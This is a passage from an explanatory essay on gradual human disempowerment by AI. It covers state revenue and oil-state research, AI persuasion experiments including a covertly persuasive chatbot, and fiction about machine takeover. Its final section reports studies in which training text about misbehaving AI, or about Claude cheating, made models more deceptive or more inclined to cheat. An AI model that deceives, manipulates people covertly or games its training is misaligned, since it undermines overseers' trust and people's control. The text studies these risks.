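Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers' need for money, workers and soldiers helped make states more responsive. A government that wanted skilled workers and a motivated army had reason to open schools and extend political rights. They add that South Korea and Taiwan invested in education and the rule of law while still autocracies, and that this helped turn them into democracies about two generations later.

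Explicit control also depends on people being needed. A strike works because production stops. An election result holds partly because officials, soldiers and taxpayers might refuse to cooperate with a loser who stayed in office. If AI agents could do the officials' and soldiers' work, the loser would have less to fear from staying, even if the voting rules had not changed.

Automating the police and the army is the clearest example of how a government could gain power. At present it has to avoid antagonising them, or the families they come from, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Individual officers can also refuse orders. A government that needs 1,000 officers to clear a square of protesters has to persuade most of them to obey, but with drones it might need only a dozen operators. AI surveillance could also identify the organisers before anyone reached the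 square. Governments that would rather keep human soldiers may still feel pressure to replace them, since an army that leaves decisions to people could be slower than its enemies.

Taxes are easier to put numbers on. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, say that taxes on work are governments' largest source of revenue. They reproduce a formula by Korinek and Lockwood for the largest share of national income that a government can raise from such taxes:

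s / (1 + εs)

Here s is the labour share, and ε measures how sensitive taxable income from work is to taxation. If ε is 1, the government can raise at most 37.5% of national income when the labour share is 60%, 31% when it is 45%, and 9% when it is 10%.

Taxes on consumption, capital or AI use could replace the lost revenue, but the government would then depend on different taxpayers. If most people lived on a basic income, a sales tax would recover only part of what the government paid them, and the companies running the AI would supply the rest of the budget.

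### How a loss in one system can spread

The economy, culture and the state could in principle keep one another in check. Voters can make a government regulate companies, and newspapers can expose corrupt ministers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also spread harm. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence governments and public attitudes.

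Workers' economic and political losses could reinforce each other. After Hammer Co. replaces its workers, its owner has more money to campaign against a tax on AI, and the workers' union, which supports the tax, has fewer members. The local newspaper loses subscribers and closes, so people get their news from AI summaries that cover the town less. The tax fails, and the next company automates sooner.

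The strength of each connection determines whether such a circle ends in a small loss of influence or a complete one. Suppose automation first reduces people's economic influence by 10 points, and each point they lose in either the economy or politics makes them lose half a point in the other. They then lose 5 points of political influence, another 2.5 points of economic influence, and so on. The losses shrink each time and add up to about 13 points in the economy and 7 in politics. If each lost point led to the loss of a full point in the other system, the losses would continue until people had no influence left. Kulveit and colleagues describe the connections without estimating their strength, and some of them may work in the opposite direction, since people who lose their jobs may organise and vote in greater numbers.

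A basic income could replace lost wages, but a government could punish a region or a group by cutting off its payments. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that redistribution makes good government more important at a time when governments have less reason to govern well. They don't conclude that redistribution is a mistake.

### The evidence from oil states

A rentier state gets most of its revenue from natural resources, usually oil, instead of from taxing its people's work. Its rulers can keep taxes low and use the money to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, so citizens have less reason to demand a say and less power to get one. Kulveit told CBS News that oil states tend to be authoritarian because they don't need most of their citizens' taxes, and that states relying on AI could end up the same way.

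Political scientists disagree about whether oil has this effect. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that comparisons between countries can mislead. For example, bad government may keep a country authoritarian and also stop other industries from growing, which leaves the country reliant on oil. Haber and Menaldo instead followed countries over time, using data from 1800 to 2006. Among 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, they found only eight in which more resource income went with less democracy. In 19 countries the two rose together, and the other 26 had no clear pattern.

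Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that Haber and Menaldo were right only about the period before the late 1970s. Before then, few countries had much oil income. In 1949 only four produced at least $100 worth of oil per person, compared with 49 in 2006. Until governments nationalised the industry, a handful of international companies also kept most of the profits. By one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

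Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without much oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil became democracies more than twice as often as oil producers. If only countries with more than $500 of oil per person count as producers, the others became democracies five times as often.

Andersen and Ross also criticised the analysis of the 53 countries for having no comparison group. An oil producer's democracy score could rise from 30 to 40 out of 100 while the scores of similar countries without oil rise from 30 to 60. An analysis of the oil producer's history alone would show progress and miss that it had fallen 20 points behind the others.

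The effect of oil appears modest. Andersen and Ross estimate that an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score over five years by about one point if the effect began in 1980, or by 4.7 points if it began in 1984. They consider both figures too low because their calculation combines autocracies and democracies, while other studies found that oil keeps autocracies in place but has no average effect on democracies. They acknowledge that they can't prove nationalisation caused the change.

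This research supports a narrower claim than the one Kulveit and colleagues make. It suggests that AI income would be more likely to help the Chinese government keep power than to end elections in the United States. But oil income replaces only taxes. Oil states still need people as clerks, police officers and soldiers, and a state that could replace them too might have even less reason to listen to its citizens.

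### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) base their version of the argument on the comparison with oil. They argue that governments and large companies invest in ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because people can threaten their hold on power. AI that replaces most workers removes the first reason and weakens the second. AI companies become the new rentiers and sell intelligence to every other business, while governments live on taxes from the AI companies.

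Drago and Laine argue that people's preference for human workers won't necessarily protect jobs such as teaching. Parents may well go on wanting human teachers, but the government will have less reason to fund schools. They expect AI to weaken that reason more than oil does, because oil runs out and AI keeps improving. Saudi Arabia has a reason to develop other industries before its oil income falls, but a state that relies on AI for its income would not. A country that taxed AI heavily to pay for a basic income could also fall behind rivals that didn't.

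Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. They say the curse is taking hold when other countries' budgets start to look like Norway's or Saudi Arabia's. But Norway is one of the best-governed countries in the world, so this sign could appear in a country whose citizens are doing very well.

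Norway was a stable democracy with a capable civil service, working courts and a critical press before it found oil. It puts its oil income into a fund that was worth more than $1.7 trillion in early 2025, or over $300,000 per person. Masi and Ricciuti, cited by Drago and Laine, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with relatively strong democracies did not. This is encouraging for countries that are already democratic. However, about 70% of Norway's revenue comes from sources other than oil, and the country still needs its people to work. Norway is evidence that good institutions can withstand a large windfall, but not that they can withstand the loss of most people's economic value.

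Autocracies with similar oil wealth have also treated their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received just over $8,000 per person a year in resource income between 1995 and 2014, and neither changed rulers in that time. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor.

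Eibl and Hertog, whose work Drago and Laine quote, explain such differences by the threats that rulers face. A ruler who fears a revolt has reason to spend on the population. Drago and Laine doubt that this incentive would protect people from a government with AI surveillance and armed drones. Oman's people became much healthier while the sultan kept his power, so welfare can improve without a gain in political influence.

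### Pensioners, constitutions and shareholders

Most pensioners have stopped working, so they produce little economic value for the state. Yet they keep the vote, politicians court them, and governments spend a great deal on them. This is good evidence against the view that governments serve only those who fund them.

But pensioners live in states that still depend on everyone else. A government that wanted to take away their vote would need officials and police officers to enforce the decision, most of whom have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Workers also accept the cost of pensions because they hope to receive one. If nearly everyone lived on payments from the state, pensioners would lose these allies. The vote might still protect people, but without the support it has had so far.

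Constitutions could supply some of that support, because they often outlast the conditions that produced them. The finding that oil has no average effect on democracies fits this view. Andersen and Ross also note that political institutions change slowly and reflect events from decades or even centuries earlier. But slow change can also make damage harder to detect. When they measured oil's effect over five years instead of one, it was almost five times as large.

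Drago and Laine accept that institutions have inertia but think incentives outweigh it in the long run. In their example, bronze weapons were so scarce that only a small elite of chariot riders could have them. This concentrated power until iron made it possible to arm much of the population, and power spread out again. Changes like these can take centuries, so on this evidence a constitution might protect people for a long time, though for less time if AI changed the economy and the army within a decade or two.

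A constitution can also be followed without giving voters much influence. Kulveit and colleagues imagine a country where people still vote and politicians still sign the laws, but the politicians rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing ones mean. Voters there would have about as much influence as the Hammer Co. committee that chooses from an agent's shortlist.

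Shareholders would still have something the state needed, so political power might pass to the owners of capital instead of disappearing. This is probably true for large owners, at least while they control what their AI systems do. Irwin and colleagues point out that multinational technology companies can move profits to low-tax countries, which gives them a threat that a dismissed bookkeeper doesn't have. But for people without shares, the result is much the same whether power passes to a few owners or to machines. Giving everyone shares would help more with income than with influence, since one small shareholder can hardly threaten to move her money abroad.

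Even large owners may be less secure than they look. International oil companies once owned or controlled most of the oil industry outside the West, and governments took it from them within a few years. Ownership protects people only as long as the state respects it, so shareholders also need a government that has reasons to obey the law if they want to keep their wealth.

### Whether AI can change voters' minds

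The argument so far has assumed that people know what they want from the government. If AI changed what they wanted, elections could continue and still give power to whoever controlled the AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect culture to affect politics in ways like this. Experiments on persuasion are a partial test of that idea.

AI systems are now more persuasive than human experts in conversation. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems beat professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the experts chose the issues, did research in advance and could win bonuses of £1,000. They also raised nearly three times as much money for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did. The AI systems seem to have won by quickly providing more information. After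 coaching, the experts could match an AI system limited to human writing speed and message length.

AI can also compete with existing campaign methods. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports similar results from experiments around elections in 2024 and 2025. After talking to a chatbot, about one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland said they would vote differently, as did one in 25 in the United States. A month later, about half of the effect remained in Britain and a third in the United States.

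All these people had agreed to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people simply use a chatbot as they like. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

- One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up.
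- Another used an ordinary chatbot.
- The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. Even if only a third of the larger effect lasted a month, as in the American follow-up, that would still leave about seven points. The covert chatbot may have had so little effect because most people rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with assigned conversations probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't force anyone to have a political argument.

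A one-point shift could decide a close election, since a tied race would end 51 to 49 if one voter in 100 switched sides. But to achieve this, a company would have to secretly push all its users in the same direction, and rival chatbots might push the other way. The experiment covered only one policy and lasted weeks, whereas culture can shape people's views over a lifetime.

Recent campaigns also suggest that attention is the main obstacle to AI persuasion. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 American midterm elections. Republicans spent about 90% of it, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. In one campaign that used chatbots to text voters, 1.7% replied, and 10–20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which is two or three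 of every 1,000 voters texted. The election result is weak evidence, because many other things affect how people vote and the Republicans might have done worse without the advertisements. The low response rate is more informative, because a chatbot can't persuade people who don't reply.

Persuasion doesn't always reduce people's control, either. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes it from manipulation because persuasion gives people reasons they can examine and reject. A voter who changes her mind after learning more about a policy may be better able to use her vote, if what she learned is true. In the election experiments, most of the chatbots' factual claims were accurate, but chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false ones.

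The small effect of covert persuasion would be less reassuring if people started asking chatbots how to vote, as many already ask them for detailed advice about their relationships. A voter who did so would be choosing the kind of open conversation that moved opinion by 21 points, and the company that trained the chatbot would not need to hide anything or get her attention.

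## Fiction about human subordination and its effect on expectations

Fiction has shaped how people picture intelligent machines for more than a century. In the best-known stories machines revolt, but gradual displacement doesn't require a revolt. In less famous stories, machines replace people or look after them until people no longer decide anything. People who know only the stories about revolts could overlook displacement because nobody is attacking them, or dismiss warnings about it as film plots.

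### Revolts

The word "robot" came into English from *R.U.R.*, a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek that opened in January 1921. In the play, a company called Rossum's Universal Robots makes artificial workers and sells them around the world. The robots eventually rise up and kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands, as they do. In the film *The Matrix* (1999), machines defeated humanity long ago. They keep people in pods to harvest energy from their bodies, while a simulation makes the prisoners believe they are leading ordinary lives.

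Audiences remember *R.U.R.* for its robot uprising, but in the play robots first displace people gradually. The general manager of the company that makes them promises that robots will make everything so cheap that nobody will be poor or have to work. Factories replace their workers, who riot and smash the robots. Governments arm the robots against the rioters and later use them as soldiers, and people stop having children. By the time the uprising begins, employers and armies have little need of people. Kulveit and colleagues describe much the same sequence of events, but theirs does not require the robots to rebel.

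### Replacement without a revolt

In Roald Dahl's story "The Great Automatic Grammatizator" (1953), Adolph Knipe, an engineer who can't get his own fiction published, builds a machine that writes stories in the style of any magazine. He then pays established authors to stop writing and let him use their names. By the end, the machine produces at least half of the novels and stories published in English. On peak days, AI has produced more than half of the new music on Deezer, but it doesn't account for more than half of plays. In Dahl's story, people read the machine's work because they think a famous author wrote it.

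A more recent example is the 2017 short film *Real Artists*, which Graham describes in *Work in the Future*. A young film-maker at a job interview learns that an AI system called Big Semi makes all the studio's films. The studio still employs people, but only for their reactions. They sit in a dark room wearing sensors while the system records their emotions and generates one version after another until it finds the best. Kulveit and colleagues raise a similar concern, that AI could search for whatever works best on an audience.

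Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano* (1952) depicts the automation of ordinary jobs. Engineers record the hand movements of a skilled machinist on tape, and the tape then runs the lathes without him. A small class of managers and engineers keeps its careers, while most other men must choose between the army and a corps that repairs roads. A computer calculates how much of everything the country needs. People have houses and appliances but little to do. When they rise up and smash the machines, some people start repairing them almost at once because they enjoy the work.

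In Marshall Brain's *Manna* (2003), software takes over management before it takes over work. A fast-food chain gives its staff headsets through which a program tells them each step of their work. Other chains adopt the program because it saves them money, and once robots can see well enough, they replace the staff too. The unemployed end up in government dormitories. In the second half of the book, the narrator moves to a community in Australia that has equally capable robots, but where every member owns a share of what the robots produce.

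In the remaining stories, machines take care of people. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground rooms, where the Machine brings them food, air, music and something like video calls. As its parts begin to fail, the music develops strange noises and the bathwater starts to smell. People complain about each fault and then get used to it. Nobody understands the whole Machine any more, so nobody can repair it when it stops, and the people underground die.

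In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), Underhill sells household robots until a new company offers better ones for free and puts him out of business. The new robots have orders to serve people and guard them from harm. They follow these orders so strictly that they forbid people to do anything dangerous and operate on the brains of those who remain unhappy.

Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) describes a world economy planned by four computers. Small problems appear, such as a steel surplus and a delayed canal. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the computers are causing them to reduce the influence of people who oppose the computers. Officials still believe they are free to reject the computers' advice. Calvin approves because she expects the computers to prevent wars and slumps.

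| Story | What machines take over | How people live | Whether people regain control |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* | Work, then war, then everything by force | Almost all die | No |
| *The Matrix* | Everything, by force | In a simulation | A few escape |
| "The Machine Stops" | Supplies and communication | Comfortably, until the system fails | No |
| "With Folded Hands" | All work and anything risky | In comfort, some after brain surgery | No |
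| "The Evitable Conflict" | Economic planning | Prosperously | No |
| *Player Piano* | Most jobs and economic planning | With enough goods but little purpose | No, their revolt fails |
| "The Great Automatic Grammatizator" | Fiction writing | Authors live on payments for not writing | No |
| *Manna* | Management, then most work | In dormitories or as part-owners | Only in the community in Australia |
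| *WALL-E* (2008) | All work and the steering of a spaceship | In comfort, on hovering chairs | Yes, the captain turns off the autopilot |

In the last seven stories, the machines carry out the purposes people gave them, as they do in the gradual scenario. *Manna* comes closest to the economic part of that scenario, because competition spreads the software from firm to firm and the outcome depends on who owns the machines. "The Evitable Conflict" best matches the transfer of decisions. Its officials are in much the same position as the Hammer Co. committee that chooses from an agent's shortlist. "The Machine Stops" shows how people might be unable to reverse the change because they have lost the necessary skills.

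Unlike the scenario, most of these stories put one machine or one company in charge. This makes a better plot, because the characters have something to blame or turn off. In *WALL-E*, the captain has spent his career making announcements while the autopilot runs the ship, and he wins back control by pressing one switch. Hammer Co. has no such switch, because turning off its own robots would not stop its competitor's.

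### How a story can change what people expect

Stories could affect expectations through repetition. Someone who has seen many films in which machines betray people may come to see betrayal as normal for machines, without remembering any particular film. Media researchers call this cultivation and first studied it in heavy television viewers. Stories can also work faster, through absorption. A viewer caught up in a plot has less attention left for arguing with it, so she may accept ideas she would question in an essay.

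Stories also give people templates, ready-made plots and images for describing something that hasn't happened. A template can influence what people talk about even if they don't believe the story. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) takes this idea from the sociologist William Gamson, who treated media as material that people select from and use in conversation.

Surveys give some support to the first two mechanisms, but science fiction does not always lead to fear. In February 2024 the firm Qualtrics surveyed 1,015 American adults about copying a human mind into a computer and making other planets habitable, two technologies that so far exist mainly in fiction. People who watched more science fiction were more in favour of both. Those who felt more immersed in it were also more likely to think that people would develop them. Other surveys have linked watching science fiction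 to support for AI and gene editing. Many of the films involved are warnings, so a frightening film may still make a technology seem exciting or within reach.

These surveys can't show that the films changed anyone's mind, because people who like technology may choose to watch science fiction. In the Qualtrics survey, how closely people followed science and technology news predicted their answers more consistently than how much science fiction they watched.

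### The imagination gap

Vicsek and Pinter looked for templates in interviews with 60 university students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, who did not study science or engineering. Half were interviewed between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and the other half between October 2024 and February 2025. The interviewers asked the students to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and asked separately what they expected to happen.

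The students described bad futures easily, often by referring to films. Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction without prompting, although only 15 said they liked it. One answered the question about a bad future with "Like the Matrix!" Eight students said science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of them had also mentioned it unprompted. Several had never seen *The Terminator*, a film series about a war against machines, but knew its plot from jokes and conversations.

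Students described good futures much more vaguely than bad ones. Many hoped for better health care or safer jobs, but few could describe a society with these improvements. Their most common idea was convenience, such as robots that wash the dishes. Only three films came up as positive examples in the interviews. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the AI futures imagination gap, and argue that people who can't picture a good future in detail will find it harder to debate which future they want or to work towards one.

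Most of the students thought science fiction exaggerated problems that could be real, while six considered it entirely unrealistic and two considered it highly realistic. One said the stories "have a little bit of truth in them" but were "terribly amplified". The students generally placed the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. A few found science fiction films too gloomy and had become more optimistic about AI in reaction.

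Using chatbots seems to have weakened the influence of films on students' expectations of AI. In the later interviews, more students drew on their own experience with tools such as ChatGPT, and students talked more about misinformation and lost jobs. In the earlier interviews, students often assumed that AI would not be truly creative for the foreseeable future, if ever. That assumption had almost disappeared by the later interviews, and some students worried that AI was already taking over artistic work.

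Sixty students in one city are not a representative sample of the public, and the interviews don't show that films cause the gap. On any subject, people may find catastrophes easier to describe than contentment, because a good life is mostly routine and has fewer events to recount. One student similarly said that a future in which everyone is satisfied offers less drama. A comparison with a technology that few famous films depict, such as new battery materials, could show how much of the gap is due to science fiction.

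For gradual displacement, the gap may matter less than the students' habit of discounting anything that resembles a film. Vicsek and Pinter warn that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because they sound like science fiction. People are less likely to dismiss displacement this way than an uprising, because it consists of ordinary events, such as a firm not replacing a bookkeeper who retires. But stories about ordinary events are less memorable, which may be why the students mentioned *The Matrix* and *The Terminator* rather than *Player Piano*. One student did mention *WALL-E* when she described a future in which people sit at home all day and are no longer useful.

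### Experiments on labels, films and dates

Experiments can test causes better than interviews, because researchers decide at random who sees what. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter ran one on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's approval. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaigners of using films to scare the public. On the political science site Good Authority, Young and Carpenter describe asking 1,000 Americans for their opinion of the weapons and which popular films and series they had seen from a list. Half answered the film questions first, so that they had science fiction in mind when they gave their opinion, and half answered them afterwards.

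Neither the phrase "killer robots" nor the reminder of science fiction increased opposition to the weapons. People who had seen a great deal of science fiction were more opposed than others, especially if they had just answered the questions about films. Young and Carpenter conclude that most people's opposition comes from worries about the weapons themselves.

The experiment compares people who had just thought about films with people who hadn't, so it can't measure the effect of a lifetime of films. Both groups had grown up with the same popular culture, and if it had made everyone a little more afraid of armed machines, their answers would still have matched. The films could have caused the difference among heavy viewers, or people who distrust such weapons may enjoy films about them.

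A forecast might change expectations more than a film does because it gives a date. In a survey experiment in March 2024, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave 2,440 American adults either no forecast or a text in which experts predicted that AI could replace people in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. The predicted date was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the version. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the three texts taken together made people more concerned about losing jobs to technology. Earlier dates generally didn't raise concern more than later ones, and no text increased support for a basic income, retraining or limits on automation.

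UC Merced's second account, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), adds that only the 2060 version significantly raised worry by itself. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found a distant date more believable. In 2024, a forecast of mass replacement by 2026 sounded extreme, so disbelief is a reasonable explanation. If so, we can infer little from the result about how people would react to a near date they believed. But it does suggest that people who place AI's dangers a century away, as the Budapest students did, won't necessarily demand action just because someone gives them an earlier date.

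Describing AI as a technology that destroys jobs may affect people's trust in politics more than their views on policy. According to the University of Vienna, Armin Granulo, Andreas Raff and Christoph Fuchs analysed survey answers from more than 37,000 people in 38 European countries. In most of the countries, the prevailing view was that AI destroys more jobs than it creates. People who held this view were less satisfied with democracy and took less part in politics. Because discontented people may also expect the worst of new technology, the researchers ran experiments in Britain and the United States, in which participants read about a future where AI either replaces workers or creates jobs. Those who read about replacement trusted democratic institutions less and were less willing to take part in political decisions about AI.

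If this effect lasts, it would worsen the cycle of economic and political losses, and it could begin before anyone loses a job. People who expect AI to replace them might withdraw from politics when they most need to influence it. The University of Vienna's account does not give the size of the effect, and a change in answers straight after reading a text may fade. If the researchers compared the two texts only with each other, the optimistic text may also have caused some of the difference by raising trust. Raff concludes that heavy emphasis on job losses in public debate can have unintended side effects on democracy. This supports describing displacement as something people can still influence, but it doesn't justify discussing it less.

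### The Citrini memo

In February 2026, a piece of fiction about displacement appeared to move the stock market. Citrini Research, an investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* on Sunday 22 February. The firm's founder, James van Geelen, wrote it with Alap Shah, who runs an AI company. It is written as a memo from June 2028 looking back on an economic collapse. The preface, which OODA Loop reprints under the same title, calls it "a scenario, not a prediction".

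Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, and other reports describe the plot:

1. Firms replace office workers with AI agents in early 2026. Profits and share prices rise, and the firms spend the savings on more AI.
2. The dismissed workers spend less. Other firms lose sales and cut costs by replacing staff with AI too.
3. Agents also undercut businesses that act as middlemen. Programmers with coding agents launch dozens of rivals to the delivery company DoorDash, and companies write their own software instead of paying for subscriptions.
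4. Software firms default on their loans, and people who used to earn high salaries default on their mortgages.
5. By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38%.

Van Geelen and Shah call this a feedback loop "with no natural brake". They use "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never reaches ordinary households, because machines don't buy consumer goods. Like the model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, their loop starts from the premise that workers are also customers, but the memo adds debt and gives a date.

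On the Monday after publication, the S&P 500 fell by 1% and the Dow Jones by 1.7%. *Will AI Doom Us All?* (McLean, 2026) puts the loss at about $700 billion, almost all of it in the first hour of trading. Literary Hub's *This week, the stock market lost $200 billion over a short story* gives a much lower figure. The S&P 500 companies were together worth roughly $60 trillion, so a 1% fall is about $600 billion. The $200 billion figure may count only some of the companies.

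Neither figure measures the effect of the memo, because investors had plenty of other news that day. Choe (2026), in *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*, explains the day's losses for the Associated Press without mentioning the memo:

- President Trump had announced on Saturday that he would raise his new tariffs from 10% to 15%.
- The security company CrowdStrike fell 9.8% after Anthropic released a tool that searches code for weaknesses.
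- Snowstorms cancelled thousands of flights, and United Airlines fell 5.2%.
- The drugmaker Novo Nordisk fell 16.4% after a disappointing trial.

IBM's shares fell 13%, which *Stock Market Update* attributes to news that Claude could help modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that many banks still use. Investors were already nervous about AI before the memo. According to *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (Choe, 2026), the S&P 500 dropped 1.6% on 12 February as investors sold companies that might lose business to AI. That fall was larger than the one on 23 February and came ten days before the memo about June 2028 was published.

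The best evidence that the memo had an effect is which companies fell. ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) reports that shares in Uber, DoorDash, Mastercard and Visa dropped soon after the memo named them. McLean makes the same point about Mastercard, DoorDash and the investment firm Blackstone, which seemed to have little else in common. Blackstone is the weakest example, because the page on that day's trading lists other investment firms, such as KKR, whose shares fell sharply over their links to software companies. A proper test would compare each named company with a similar one that the memo left out. If payment companies it didn't name fell as much as Visa, the memo was probably not the cause.

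It is odd that the memo could affect prices, since it contained no new facts. Heath Terry, who leads technology research at the bank Citi, said it showed "how fragile the investor sentiment is right now", according to ThinkAdvisor. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Krugman compares the reaction to Orson Welles's 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which some listeners took for news of a real Martian invasion. In his view, both audiences were already uneasy, in 1938 because of the Depression and the threat of war. The comparison is imperfect because investors knew that the memo was a scenario. They may have been reacting to its argument, or they may have expected other investors to sell, which could lose them money even if they thought the story was nonsense.

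The memo also worked as a template in Vicsek and Pinter's sense. Many investors had a vague worry that AI would hurt software companies, and the memo gave them a plot with dates, percentages and company names. Literary Hub notes that Citrini Research believes stories move markets more than anything else. Shah said he wanted to "galvanize folks a little bit". According to Mint, he also suggested that governments tax windfall gains from AI to protect displaced workers and consumer demand. But he said the software business wouldn't erode overnight, a much milder view than the memo's.

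### Objections to the memo

Most economists who responded thought AI might disrupt many businesses but doubted that this would cause a slump. Krugman objected that productivity gains have winners. If AI makes insurance and software cheaper, customers spend the savings on something else, which makes up for workers and investors spending less. He couldn't think of a case in which technological disruption of an industry had caused a general economic crisis. Streaming, for example, wiped out video rental stores within a few years without a recession. The one exception he allowed was that losers with large debts might have to cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs. He saw no evidence of this, but the memo's story of defaulting homeowners and software firms depends on it.

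Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities made a similar point in a report that Lichtenberg summarises. Flight argued that total demand would collapse only if wages disappeared and the owners of capital spent nothing, but profits go into investment, dividends and taxes. Replacing office workers on this scale would also need vastly more computing power, which would drive up its price until people were cheaper again for some tasks. This limit holds only while computing is scarce, as Restrepo's model also implies. Flight also noted that job advertisements for software engineers were 11% higher than a year earlier, though employment of the youngest developers has fallen.

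*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) gives a mathematical version of the loop that helps show where the two sides disagree. Workers spend a larger share of their income than owners of capital do. If workers spend 80% and owners 20%, a labour share of 60% produces $56 of consumer spending for every $100 of income. If the labour share falls to 45%, consumer spending falls to $47. This $9 drop is the memo's mechanism. But if AI also raises total income from $100 to $132, as on the extreme path of Korinek and colleagues, consumer spending rises to about $62.

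Someone still has to buy the remaining $70 of output, compared with $44 earlier. The buyers could be companies building data centres, the government or customers abroad. Krugman and Flight expect the gains to be spent in some such way, while van Geelen and Shah expect households' debts to cause a crisis first. Chen considers the crisis possible because the richest fifth of Americans account for an estimated 47–65% of consumer spending and often do office work that AI can do. A fall in their income would therefore hit spending and mortgages harder than one would expect from the number of lost jobs.

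Chen distinguishes three outcomes, depending on how quickly AI takes over tasks and how quickly new work for people appears. If new work appears fast enough, the labour share holds up. If it appears more slowly, the share falls and then settles at a lower level. Falling sales and automation drive each other on without limit only if AI improves faster than some critical rate. The short proof of this result doesn't establish the critical rate. In its formula, faster replacement of workers makes the labour share more stable, the opposite of what Chen concludes. The three outcomes still help sort the disagreement, and Chen presents the paper as a stress test, not a forecast.

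The economist Anil Kashyap objected to the scenario's speed, saying in the Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* that it has large organisations responding "way, way more quickly than is plausible". The centre also asked a panel of finance experts whether an AI productivity boom would substantially reduce the share prices of firms with many office workers. Weighted by confidence, 61% were uncertain, 29% disagreed and 10% agreed. The question did not cover the slump described in the memo, but the result suggests that experts did not share the market's alarm. Krishna Guha of the investment bank Evercore told clients that the scenario would need "extreme and improbable conditions", according to Claims Journal (2026). Noah Smith's main argument in *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* (2026) is that AI might take people's jobs without crashing the economy, and that governments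 would know how to respond if it did.

Pierre Yared, the acting head of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, called the memo "an interesting piece of science fiction". The description is fair, but it doesn't address the argument about debt. Vicsek and Pinter warn about this kind of reaction, in which people decline to examine a claim because it resembles fiction.

Some critics accepted a slower version. Lichtenberg reports that the Financial Times columnist Robert Armstrong, who sided with the sceptics, discussed the possibility of an "Engels' pause". The economist Robert Allen gave this name to a period in early industrial Britain when output per person grew while wages stagnated. Such a pause is closer to gradual displacement than the memo's scenario is, because people could lose income for decades without a crisis that forces governments to act, whereas unemployment of 10.2% would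 probably bring a political response within months.

The memo's timetable has not matched events well so far. In the memo, layoffs spread through office work in early 2026, but American payroll records showed no large job losses across the economy up to June. The labour share fell during the year, but by less than a percentage point. These figures don't show whether the loop could start later.

### Stories in AI training data

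Fiction may also influence AI systems themselves, because language models learn from text that includes stories about machines turning on people. Researchers trained otherwise similar models on text with different amounts of discussion about AI that misbehaves. Models that saw more of it chose harmful or deceptive actions more often in tests, and models that saw extra text about well-behaved AI did so less often. Later training to make the models helpful and harmless reduced the difference but didn't remove it. Researchers at Anthropic also trained models on invented documents that described Claude as a system that cheats to get higher scores in training. This made the models more inclined to cheat, although standard safety training removed the most extreme behaviour. Much of the text in these experiments was artificial, and it was far more concentrated than fiction is in ordinary training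 data, so the effect of novels and films is probably smaller. The experiments also measured lying and cheating, which matter more for a revolt than for gradual displacement. The machines in *Manna* and "With Folded Hands" displace people by following their instructions, and a model that had learned only from stories about obedient robots could do the same.

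## What slows or reverses displacement

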